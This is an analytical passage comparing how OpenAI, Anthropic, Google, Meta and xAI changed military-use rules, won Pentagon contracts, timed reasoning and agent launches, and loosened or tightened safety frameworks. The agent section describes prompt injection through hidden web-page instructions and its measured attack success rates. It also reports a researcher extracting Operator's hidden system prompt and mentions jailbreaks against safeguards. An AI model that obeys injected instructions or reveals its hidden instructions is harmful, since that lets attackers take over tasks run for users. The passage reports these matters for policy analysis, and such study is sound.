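Meta's timing has another possible explanation. On 1 November Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some with links to the People's Liberation Army, had used Llama 2 to build a chatbot for military tasks. According to GZERO Media, the chatbot's intended uses included intelligence analysis and command decisions. Gizmodo's *Meta Wants You to Know It Really Loves America* suggested that the embarrassment might explain Meta's sudden interest in American defence. It may explain why Meta published on the following Monday, but it cannot explain fourteen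 partnerships, some with work in progress.

Clegg's stated reasons were that American models should beat Chinese ones and that a world standard for open-source AI would emerge with or without the United States. The second is also a commercial aim. Fortune (2024) counted 13 uses of "open source" in the body of his post, although the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the term's definition, does not accept that Llama qualifies. Here competition between companies probably did shape a military decision, and nothing in the lab's corporate structure stood against it.

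### Google withdraws its 2018 pledge

Google's rule was older than the others and came out of protests by its own staff. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which Google had supplied AI to analyse drone footage, and dozens resigned the next month (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Google decided not to renew the contract. On 7 June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published principles ruling out AI for weapons, for other technologies made mainly "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

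In the same post, Pichai committed Google to keep working with the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. Google's cloud business later won valuable government contracts, according to Hays (2024) in *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies*.

Google removed both refusals on 4 February 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported the change that day. Google's announcement, *Responsible AI*, did not mention the removal, as Bicheno (2025) also pointed out in *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others*. Google now promised to stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and to assess whether the benefits of particular work substantially outweigh the risks. Both ideas were already in the 2018 principles. Without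 the specific refusals, Google could now consider, under these general tests, weapons projects that it would once have had to turn down. Its product policies and terms of use continued to prohibit illegal uses, among others.

Google's stated reason was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", in which it thought democracies should lead. Like OpenAI and Meta, it described the competition as one between countries. None of the labs publicly cited a rival American lab as its reason for changing its rules. This is only weak evidence that such rivals did not matter, because a lab would rather tell Washington that China is racing ahead than that it is losing a contract to OpenAI.

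### Four contracts and the records behind them

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but not with Meta. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reports that the firms were to develop agents for unspecified national security missions. The office's head, Doug Matty, said that commercially available systems would speed up the use of AI in fighting, intelligence and administration. xAI announced a product line called Grok for Government immediately afterwards.

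These awards should count as one parallel action because, although four labs had agreed to sell, a single buyer chose the date and the spending ceiling. The ceiling is also a poor measure of intensity, since the department does not have to spend all of it.

Some of the terms became public more than a year later. The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents and amendments. In September 2026 it reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that all four companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making".

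The four contracts share a good deal more than that:

- Under an "information sharing" provision, the companies advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and may receive test data, plans and briefings on military operations in return.
- Engineers and policy experts from each company take part in simulated scenarios with military staff.
- The companies forecast the risks that their own future models may pose.
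- The Pentagon expects repeated refinement of the models for areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems".

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the risk forecasting a conflict of interest, since the companies would be reporting on the dangers of their own products. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, doubted OpenAI's and Anthropic's professed firm limits on autonomous weapons because, she argued, the companies had proclaimed them after signing contracts to build "autonomous systems". That phrase alone does not fully support her doubt, since an autonomous system could be a weapon, a supply vehicle or a program that sorts reports.

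A single Pentagon template for four suppliers would explain the shared wording more simply than convergence between the labs. The wording still shows that, in July 2025, a lab under a nonprofit and a lab with a mission trust accepted the same stated military purpose as Google and xAI. This fits the *no effect* version of the claim, though the released pages may not include every difference between the contracts.

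The government redacted large parts of the contracts, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It withheld the descriptions of new deliverables added in later versions, as well as the entire "System Oversight" section of a 27 February 2026 amendment with OpenAI that covered use on classified networks. The Intercept notes that none of the documents it received from the Google and xAI contracts has an oversight section. But at publication it was still waiting for the other companies' classified-network agreements. The comparison is therefore between OpenAI's later contract and its rivals' earlier ones, and does not yet show that OpenAI negotiated oversight and the others did not.

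Two further documents suggest that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to reduce how often its model refused military requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept that the signed agreement bars mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Even if that is accurate, a ban on directing autonomous weapons is narrower than the 2024 rule against developing or using any weapons.

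### The completed table

The table below combines the policy changes with the contracts. DeepSeek has no row because a Chinese lab does not compete for American defence work.

| Lab | Structure's prediction | Direction | Date | Terms | Intensity | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unclear | Looser | 10 January 2024 | Military ban deleted; ban on developing or using weapons kept | Anduril partnership; contract of up to $200 million | Clarity; security work that fits the mission |
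| Anthropic | Unclear | Looser | 26 June 2024 | Foreign intelligence analysis for chosen agencies; weapons ban kept | Claude on Palantir's classified system; contract of up to $200 million | Serving elected governments |
| Meta | Permitted | Looser for chosen users | 4 November 2024 | US defence users and allies exempt; ban kept for others | Fourteen named partners; no July 2025 contract | American lead over China; open-source standard |
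| Google | Permitted | Looser | 4 February 2025 | Weapons and surveillance pledge removed; general tests kept | Earlier defence work; contract of up to $200 million | Global competition; democracies should lead |
| xAI | Permitted | New contract, no reported rule change | 14 July 2025 | Language common to all four contracts | Contract of up to $200 million | No rule change to explain |

OpenAI and Anthropic are marked "unclear" because neither company's stated purpose mentions the military. OpenAI's ban on military use was in its usage policy, not its charter. A director could sincerely believe that helping to defend a democracy benefits humanity, or that selling to any military does not.

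### Why the order is awkward

OpenAI, which a nonprofit controlled, loosened its rules first, followed by Anthropic, Meta and then Google, which changed its principles almost thirteen months after OpenAI had rewritten its policy. This is close to the reverse of the order we would expect if a strong governance structure could slow a lab from following its rivals, even without stopping it. In that case, the ordinary companies should have loosened their rules first, and the labs with a mission-based body should have held out longest.

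OpenAI's case is particularly hard to reconcile with the *breaking point* version, which expects restraint to last while it brings little competitive disadvantage. When OpenAI loosened its limit on military use in January 2024, none of the other four labs had yet loosened a published one, and the work OpenAI cited was a cybersecurity project. Both facts suggest that this was an easy time for the nonprofit to keep the limit.

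Four labs are too few for much confidence. Even if structure made no difference and every order were equally likely, the two mission-based labs would come first and second, in either order, one time in six. The order is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that a mission-based structure causes delay, and a defender of that idea has several replies.

One explanation is that Google's lateness had little to do with its corporate form. Its pledge was a settlement with employees who had shown they would resign, and withdrawing it risked another revolt. Hays reports that layoffs across the technology industry after the pandemic had made such protests less likely, which would help explain why Google could act in 2025. On this account, the workforce restrained Google, and a comparison of legal forms would not show that.

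Google also needed the change less. Its rule had always allowed military work other than weapons and certain surveillance, and it already had military contracts. OpenAI's rule was broad enough to cast doubt on whether it could join a DARPA project to secure software. A broad ban interferes with ordinary business sooner than a narrow one, whoever controls the company. This seems the best of the replies, and it changes how to interpret the dates. In January 2024 OpenAI gave up a blanket ban and kept a ban on weapons, which left it roughly where Google had stood since 2018. A year later Google gave up its own weapons pledge, while Anthropic's ban was still in place in March 2026. OpenAI was therefore the first lab to loosen any military limit, but Google, the ordinary corporation, was the first to withdraw its promise about weapons.

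A third reply from those who think structure matters is that neither lab had a strong structure in working order. OpenAI's nonprofit had full legal control in January 2024, but its board had lost the fight over Altman only seven weeks earlier and had new members. Anthropic's Trust did not yet appoint a majority of the directors. This reply may well be right, but it needs care because it can be used to explain away any result.

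Listing the labs by when they first did defence work gives yet another order. Google comes first, with Project Maven, followed by OpenAI with DARPA, Anthropic through AWS, Meta through its contractors, and xAI. The first and last are both ordinary for-profit companies. Company age explains this order about as well as anything does, since Google had been selling to large organizations for years before the other labs had a model to offer.

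Money and distribution help to explain why all the labs wanted the work. Hays describes companies under pressure to show returns on enormous spending, and quotes an unnamed AI executive who called the rush for defence customers "a massive land grab". The quote supports the competition explanation, though it comes from only one anonymous source. Hays also notes that Microsoft, which backs OpenAI, had just won approval for defence agencies to use OpenAI's models on its cloud for less sensitive information, and that Amazon, Anthropic's largest backer, was perhaps the Pentagon's biggest cloud provider. A lab may loosen its rules because its investor already has defence customers, rather than because it fears a rival.

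On the dates alone, Google is the lab most likely to have followed others, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acted before it. But Google's structure contained no restraint for competition to override. OpenAI did have such a restraint in its mission, but it acted before any of the others had changed a rule it could match. It could still have been trying to catch up with Google's existing defence business, or to get ahead of rivals it expected to seek defence work. Showing either would take evidence of what OpenAI's leaders were thinking in late 2023, which the dates and policy texts do not provide.

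## Comparing release dates of reasoning models and agents

The Pentagon chose the date of the July 2025 contracts, but each lab decides when to launch its own products, so launch dates may be better evidence of how the labs respond to one another. Between September 2024 and February 2025, four of the five labs and DeepSeek released their first reasoning models. Over roughly the same period and the following months, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released agents that operate a computer through its screen and agents that write code.

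### Reasoning models

The table lists each lab's first reasoning model. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). It was available to some developers and to paying ChatGPT users, who could send it 30 messages a week.

| Lab | Model | Date | Who could use it at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | Paying ChatGPT users, some developers |
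| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | Developers, as a public preview |
| DeepSeek (comparison) | R1 | 20 January 2025 | Anyone, including to download and modify |
| xAI | Grok 3 (Think) | 17 February 2025 | Subscribers to X's top tier |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | Developers and paying users |
| Meta | None by 24 February 2025 | | |

Google's date comes from its developer change log, and Claude's comes from Anthropic. xAI's website dates its Grok 3 announcement 19 February, but the company presented the model on a livestream late on 17 February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025).

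DeepSeek's place in the order depends on whether a preview counts as a release. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under a licence that allows commercial use (DeepSeek, 2025). *Reasoning Revealed* describes a lighter version that DeepSeek had put on its website in November 2024, free for up to 50 messages a day. Counting from that preview would put DeepSeek ahead of Google.

The labs also differed in how much of their models' reasoning they showed users. OpenAI hid o1's intermediate steps. The four labs that followed it, DeepSeek, Google, xAI and Anthropic, did not copy this choice and all displayed theirs in some form. OpenAI, the lab under a nonprofit, was therefore the least open of the five in this respect.

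When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, Willison (2025), in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, named Meta's Llama and Mistral's models as the only big families still without an official reasoning model. Meta was by then 165 days behind OpenAI. It had no mission-based body to slow it down, and its founder could have ordered a response to o1 on the day it launched. Meta's governance structure therefore did not cause its delay, so one should be careful about interpreting Anthropic's similar wait as restraint.

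Google continued to treat reasoning as experimental well into 2025. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had thinking on by default, as an experimental model on 25 March 2025. Stable versions of its thinking models followed on 17 June, almost six months after Google first previewed one. By February 2026 it was previewing Gemini 3.1 Pro. Counting only stable releases would give Google a much later date than counting previews.

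### How likely the cluster is by chance

The five first releases in the table fall within 165 days. How often would five dates fall this close together if each were equally likely to fall anywhere in a two-year period (730 days) and no lab's date depended on another's?

The cluster covers a fraction f of the whole period, here 165/730, or about 0.226. Any of the n dates could be the earliest.

- If the earliest date leaves room for a full window of length f after it, each of the other n − 1 dates lands in that window with probability f. This case contributes n(1 − f)fⁿ⁻¹.
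- If the earliest date falls within the last f of the period, all the others must too, and they are bound to be close enough together. This case contributes fⁿ.

Adding the two gives n·fⁿ⁻¹ − (n − 1)·fⁿ. For five releases, that is 5 × 0.226⁴ − 4 × 0.226⁵, or about 1.1%.

How strong this result looks depends on choices that an analyst usually makes after seeing the dates. A longer period makes the same cluster look more surprising, and the choice of labs can have the same effect. The five releases include DeepSeek, the comparison case, but leave out Meta.

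| Labs and period | Chance of a cluster of 165 days or less |
|---|---|
| Five releases, 365 days | 13% |
| Five releases, 730 days | 1.1% |
| Five releases, 1 January 2024 to 31 October 2026 (1,035 days) | 0.3% |
| Meta in place of DeepSeek, at least four of the five clustered, 1,035 days | 6% |

The last row uses a slightly longer formula because any one of the five labs could be the exception. It also assumes that Meta's first reasoning model came later in the period. Replacing one lab raises the chance about twentyfold. The rule for listing actions would have fixed the 1,035-day period in advance, so the last row is probably the fairest of the four. Its result, 6%, narrowly misses the one-in-twenty standard.

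Even the lowest figure is evidence only against coincidence, and it does not mean that competition is 99.7% likely to be the explanation. The calculation assumes that the dates are independent, and many things besides rivalry can make them dependent. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which OpenAI published the day it released o1-preview, described large-scale reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) on the model's chain of reasoning. Every other lab then knew that the approach worked. Shared technology of this kind predicts the same cluster of dates as a race does, so the cluster is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

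The gaps between successive releases in the cluster are 98, 32, 28 and 7 days. Anthropic can't have built Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the week after Grok 3 came out, though it could have moved its own launch by a few days. It could have built the model in response to o1, which came out more than five months earlier. Rivals' launches can affect a lab's decision to start a project or to ship one, and the dates alone don't show which.

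### Computer use and coding agents

A model with computer use looks at screenshots and moves the cursor, clicks and types. Of the three labs that led on agents, Anthropic was the first to offer this, in a public beta of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Lab | Product | Date | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude computer use | 22 October 2024 | Developers, public beta |
| Google | Project Mariner, a browser agent | December 2024 | A small group of testers |
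| OpenAI | Operator | 23 January 2025 | US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent, which absorbed Operator | 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT users with agent mode |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 7 October 2025 | Developers, preview |
| Google | Computer use in Gemini 3 Pro and Flash | 29 January 2026 | Developers, preview |

The AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, an independent catalogue entry, has the same date for Claude's release.

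These launches look clustered if Project Mariner counts as Google's first release, but not if Gemini 2.5 Computer Use does. With Project Mariner, the three labs' first releases span 93 days, and three dates chosen independently at random from a two-year period would fall that close together about 4% of the time. With Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, the span is 350 days and the chance is 47%. Both choices are defensible, because Project Mariner shows that Google had a working agent early, while Gemini 2.5 Computer Use was the first one that developers in general could build on.

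Coding agents give a third set of dates.

| Lab | Product | Date | Terms of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code | 24 February 2025 | Limited research preview |
| OpenAI | Codex | Mid-May 2025 | Preview |
| Google | Jules | 19–20 May 2025 | Open beta, announced in December 2024 |
| Google | Gemini CLI | June 2025 | Free and open source |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro for custom tools | 19 February 2026 | Developer preview |

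ETCentric's *Anthropic Introduces a New Claude Hybrid Reasoning Model* (2025) records the limits on Claude Code, which, like Gemini CLI, works from a developer's command line. The version of Gemini 3.1 Pro in the last row suits agents that combine shell commands with a developer's own tools. xAI belongs in neither table for this early period. It launched DeepSearch with Grok 3 and called it its "first agent", but DeepSearch searches the web and writes up what it finds.

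OpenAI was the first to offer hands-on access to a reasoning model, and Anthropic was the first to offer it for computer use and coding agents, so a lab with a mission-based body led in all three categories. Google, however, announced its coding agent, Jules, two months before Anthropic announced Claude Code. These dates give little support to the view that a mission-based body makes a lab slower. They are less of a problem for those who think structure matters but never expected it to slow a lab down, because both labs' stated purposes involve building advanced AI and neither rules out being first.

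Anthropic's record is the most useful comparison because its legal form stayed the same throughout. It released a reasoning model more than five months after OpenAI, but it offered computer use three months before OpenAI did. Its legal form therefore can't explain why it was late in one category and early in the other. The engineering priorities and skills of its staff are a more likely explanation. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* supports this, describing a great deal of trial and error before a breakthrough, followed by quick progress.

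### What structure could have changed

One lab's charter could not have stopped other labs from learning how to train a reasoning model. But its board or trust could still affect when the lab released its own, who got access and what safeguards the model had.

The labs described their preparations somewhat differently. OpenAI said that o1-preview had gone through board-level review, including by its Safety and Security Committee, and that the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that test models, had early access to a research version. Anthropic had both institutes test the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and METR also assessed it. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) presented models that were "still in training" and mentioned a risk framework from the week before, but did not mention outside testing. DeepSeek's announcement of R1 covered benchmark scores, licence terms and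 prices.

This pattern fits the *manner only* version of the claim. But a launch post is a poor guide to what testing took place, and the timing of labs' full safety reports is a separate question. It is also unclear what the board-level review changed, because OpenAI did not describe any delay, restriction or safeguard that its committee had insisted on. The public record would look the same whether the committee changed the product or approved it once it was finished.

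Anthropic's computer use and OpenAI's Operator allow a closer comparison because they do nearly the same job. The entries for Claude draw on Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) and *Model Card Addendum*, a technical account of the model. The entries for Operator draw on OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* and *Operator System Card* (both 2025).

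| Measure | Claude computer use, October 2024 | Operator, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Developers, through Anthropic, Amazon or Google | US subscribers to a $200-a-month plan |
| Where it runs | In software that the developer sets up | In a browser that OpenAI hosts |
| Weaknesses disclosed | Hidden instructions on web pages; trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming | Hidden instructions on web pages; mistakes that are hard to reverse; trouble with slideshows and calendars |
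| Confirmation steps | Developers advised to keep a person involved in sensitive tasks | Operator trained to ask before orders, emails and other significant actions |
| Other limits | Steered away from posting on social media and using government websites | Trained to refuse banking transactions and decisions on job applications |
| Monitoring | Classifiers (programs that flag misuse) | A second model that can pause the task |

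Operator's release was tighter on most of these measures. It asked users to take over when it needed a password or payment details, and it required them to watch closely on email and financial sites. Johann Rehberger, a researcher, obtained its hidden instructions, and Willison (2025) published part of them in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*. The instructions required Operator to seek confirmation before the final step of any task with outside effects, such as a purchase or a deletion, but not before intermediate steps such as adding an item to a cart.

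Anthropic left more of the safety precautions to its customers. It advised them to start with low-risk tasks, run Claude on a separate virtual machine, limit its access to sensitive data, and restrict which websites it could reach. Developers could follow this advice to build something as cautious as Operator, or they could ignore it.

This difference is hard to attribute to governance structure, because both labs had a mission-based governing body. The difference in customers explains it better. Developers can add a confirmation step to the software they build around a model, whereas someone ordering groceries through Operator cannot. OpenAI had also had three months to observe Anthropic's beta. Each lab might well have chosen the other's safeguards if it had been releasing the other's product.

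Anthropic's beta was unreliable, which limited its usefulness and the harm it could do. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, Claude succeeded 14.9% of the time, or 22% when it could take more steps, compared with about 72% for people. Anthropic tested the feature for abuse and found that people might use it to create accounts in bulk or get around age checks, though it judged none of these risks imminent.

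Anthropic also gave a safety reason for releasing computer use early. It judged that adding the capability while its models needed only AI Safety Level 2 safeguards was better than adding it for the first time to a much more dangerous model. This is a serious argument, and it makes the release *mission-compatible conduct* as Anthropic's leaders read their mission. But a company that wanted to be first would be expected to make the same argument. Sincere safety concerns and commercial motives both favored the same release date, so the date isn't evidence of which mattered.

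If the labs released early to deal with problems while the stakes were low, the worst problems should have been under control by the time the models grew more capable. The main weakness both labs disclosed at launch was prompt injection, in which hidden instructions on a web page or in a file divert the model from its task. When Anthropic later put Claude Opus 4.5 into a browser extension, it measured an attack success rate of about 1% against an attacker with 100 attempts at each test environment. Anthropic called this a significant improvement that "still represents meaningful risk". In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, direct attacks through chat rarely worked, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

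So Anthropic's reasoning was partly right, since its defences improved. But neither lab required a solution before selling agents. A board might have insisted on one if it read "benefits all of humanity" or "responsible" strictly, or thought disclosure and confirmation steps sufficient if it read those words more loosely. By the rule for ambiguous cases, both releases count as "unclear", and neither is evidence of *competitive override*.

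### Whether rivals moved the dates

The best evidence of competition would be a lab launching a product early because of a rival, especially if it cut testing short to do so. Altman came close to describing such a launch a week after DeepSeek released R1, when he welcomed the new competitor on X and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. He did not name the releases or mention any effect on testing, and a chief executive has reason to sound energetic when a cheaper rival has just embarrassed his company. Still, his post is a leader's own account of a rival affecting release dates, so it deserves more weight than any of the clustering calculations.

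Other signs are weaker. Willison (2025) noted in *Introducing Operator* that Operator's interface looked very similar to Anthropic's demonstration from the previous October. OpenAI may have copied the design, but a chat box next to a picture of a browser is a fairly obvious way to let someone supervise an agent. OpenAI had also trained a new model for Operator, and that work may well have begun before Anthropic's launch.

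Anthropic had commercial reasons to hurry. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, The Decoder, a news site, reported that the company wanted to overtake OpenAI in sales to developers and reach three times OpenAI's revenue from them by 2027. That ambition makes it plausible that Anthropic was responding to rivals, but it doesn't show that they influenced any particular release date.

The launch announcements do not establish whether rivals' launches influenced the release dates. DeepSeek advertised R1 as performing "on par with OpenAI-o1", and Anthropic pointed out that its upgraded Claude beat o1-preview on a coding test, so the labs evidently measured themselves against one another. But the announcements of o1-preview, R1, Grok 3, Claude's computer use and Operator do not cite a rival's launch as the reason for their timing, and companies rarely volunteer such a reason. Internal launch plans,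 sworn testimony or accounts from the staff who ran the safety tests would be much better evidence.

A change of release date would count as overriding corporate structure if, for example, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had wanted another month of testing and management had released the model anyway. The change alone, even if proven, would not be enough, because no charter or trust agreement told OpenAI or Anthropic when to release a model.

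## Comparing changes to safety commitments

From 2023 on, the labs put in writing what they would do before training or releasing a dangerous model. These safety frameworks are a better test than launch dates of whether competition overrides corporate structure, because readers can compare the commitments in successive dated versions, and because several labs mention their rivals in the text.

### Anthropic's pledge, 2023 to 2025

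Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy matched levels of model capability with sets of required safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, describes the central promise as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

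Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. From October 2024, its policy also let it lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Karnofsky admits that outsiders could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself irrevocably.

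Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. The dates and reasons below come from the company's public list of versions (Anthropic, 2026) and the changelog in the policy's July 2026 edition.

| Version | Old duty | New duty | Stated reason | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Test models every three months, with preset tests | Test every six months and argue that models are far from danger thresholds | Frequent deadlines crowded out better testing | Mixed; also added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
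| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Define tests for the next safety level while building models at the current one | Reconsider every threshold at each upgrade of safeguards | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels | Mixed; also added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Guard against all insiders except highly sophisticated, state-compromised ones | Exempt sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders | Theft by insiders adds little to the relevant risks | Looser |
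| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Pause if safeguards are inadequate | Delay only in listed situations; publish safety goals and risk reports | One lab's pause may not lower overall risk | Looser on pausing, tighter on reporting |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Ambiguous threshold for automated AI research | Threshold tied to the overall pace of AI progress | Clarification | Neither |
| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | Consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust on outside reviewers | Trust approves reviewers, can request reviews and gets regular briefings | None in the changelog | Tighter |
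| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Earlier threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Revised threshold | Closer fit to the threat | Unclear |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Show unredacted risk reports to all regular staff | Show them to at least 200 employees; disclose when the public version has redactions | Sensitive content, company growth | Mixed |

The loss of the pledge to pause in version 3.0 matters more than all the other changes in the table combined. A simple tally would misleadingly suggest that the policy had no overall direction, because one revision only loosened it and one only tightened it.

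The May 2025 change is the most suspicious of the smaller ones because of its timing. It narrowed the security standard for ASL-3, the level for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. The following week, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to trigger that level. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, accused the company of weakening its rules just as they began to constrain it.

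Anthropic's explanation does not mention rivals. It argued that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request) was more likely than theft to cause this. Few employees could steal a model anyway. This is a reasonable argument about risk, but Anthropic could have made it in October 2024, when the model was not yet awaiting release. The main question is whether the company could have met the older standard by launch day. If it could not, it had to choose between narrowing the rule and holding back a product, and competition would have affected that choice.

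### Version 3.0 and the reasons for it

Under its old policy, Anthropic promised to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever anyone else did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, replaced this promise with a list of what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals and a list of what the whole industry ought to do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the second list alone.

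Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its own plans differ most clearly for models that could help skilled teams create weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not misuse or steal such a model, which would probably require security near the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research institute. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and to give governments some policy advice.

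In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic still commits to delaying "highly capable" models in two situations. These are roughly models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs.

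Neither situation covers a close race against at least one careless rival. Anthropic may still pause in such a race, as version 3.1 spells out, but it has no duty to. This is also where a pause would put it at the greatest disadvantage. Under the *breaking point* version of the claim about competition, labs give up restraint when it becomes a serious disadvantage, and Anthropic has written something close to that into its own policy.

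Jared Kaplan was discussing this change when he spoke to TIME about competitors "blazing ahead", a remark preserved in Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). In the same interview, as quoted by Futurism, he said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the change besides competition. One was that its safety tests were inconclusive. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials were also ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time they finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other labs to act, but they were not going to be persuaded by ambiguous evidence that a threshold had been crossed.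 It added that US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that the highest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND describes its fifth security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible".

Two of these reasons, weak tests and a change in politics, would have applied even to a lab with no rivals. They explain why the old policy was hard to operate, but they do not by themselves explain why Anthropic should stop promising to pause, since a company that cannot tell whether its model is dangerous could respond by waiting. To justify dropping the promise, Anthropic relied on the collective action argument, which is about rivals.

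Anthropic also withdrew the pledge before competition made it harder to keep, as the company expected it would. It concedes in the policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful lab pauses while careless ones press on, "has not yet arisen". The company had kept the pledge while doing so was manageable, meeting the ASL-3 standard alone and at what it called reasonable cost.

### Competitor clauses at the other labs

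Google published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and the second on 4 February 2025, the day it withdrew its pledge on weapons. In the second version, Google said its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because some protections do society little good unless everyone applies them. Quartz's *How Big Tech learned to love America's military* describes this as Google suggesting it would follow its guidelines only if competitors did, which is a little stronger than "might depend". The third version, in September 2025, extended the framework to cover harmful manipulation and models that resist human control. The April 2026 revision strengthened more commitments than it weakened.

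OpenAI added its competitor clause in the second version of its Preparedness Framework, on 15 April 2025. The first version, from December 2023, allowed OpenAI to deploy only models whose remaining risk it scored as "medium" or lower. The second let OpenAI deploy a model with "High" capability once safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It also let OpenAI relax those safeguards if a rival released a comparable system without them. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would already have increased the danger to the world, so its own safeguards would achieve less.

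| Lab and date | Trigger | What the lab may or must do | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | May leave its own protocols unadopted | None in the clause |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival fields a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards | Announce it, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise |
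| Anthropic, February 2026 | All relevant rivals have contained catastrophic risk | Must match them, and delay until it does | Needs strong evidence about rivals |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No rival is close to a highly capable model | Must contain the risk, and delay until it does | Ends with the lead |

The terms differ a good deal. OpenAI has to announce that it is using its clause, which gives outsiders something to check, while Google's clause has no such requirement. The two labs with mission-based bodies wrote the more detailed clauses, which fits the *manner only* version. But the comparison covers only three companies, and OpenAI's lawyers may simply have been more thorough than Google's. A clause that permits lower safeguards also doesn't show that a lab has lowered them.

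Meta's commitment also depended on its rivals, though less explicitly. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, and a model no longer meets that condition once a competitor's offers the same help. Meta quietly narrowed the framework's scope in March 2025 and gave no reason.

### Late and missing reports

A framework also loses force if the lab does not report on its models in time. Three such cases from the spring of 2025 became well known.

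- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March without a model card, the document that describes a model's testing and limits. It said that the release was experimental and that a card would follow with general availability. A short card appeared in mid-April, after about three weeks of public use.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card, its equivalent. A spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get one.
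- xAI published a draft framework on 10 February and promised a revised version within three months. The deadline passed on 10 May without a public explanation, and the finished framework came out on 20 August.

Google and OpenAI each argued that the reporting duty didn't cover their model, Google because the model was "experimental" and OpenAI because GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. But Google had promised governments to report on significant public releases, and hundreds of thousands of people can use an experimental model as easily as a finished one. OpenAI had the better excuse, since it had stronger models than GPT-4.1, but it also decided for itself what counts as frontier.

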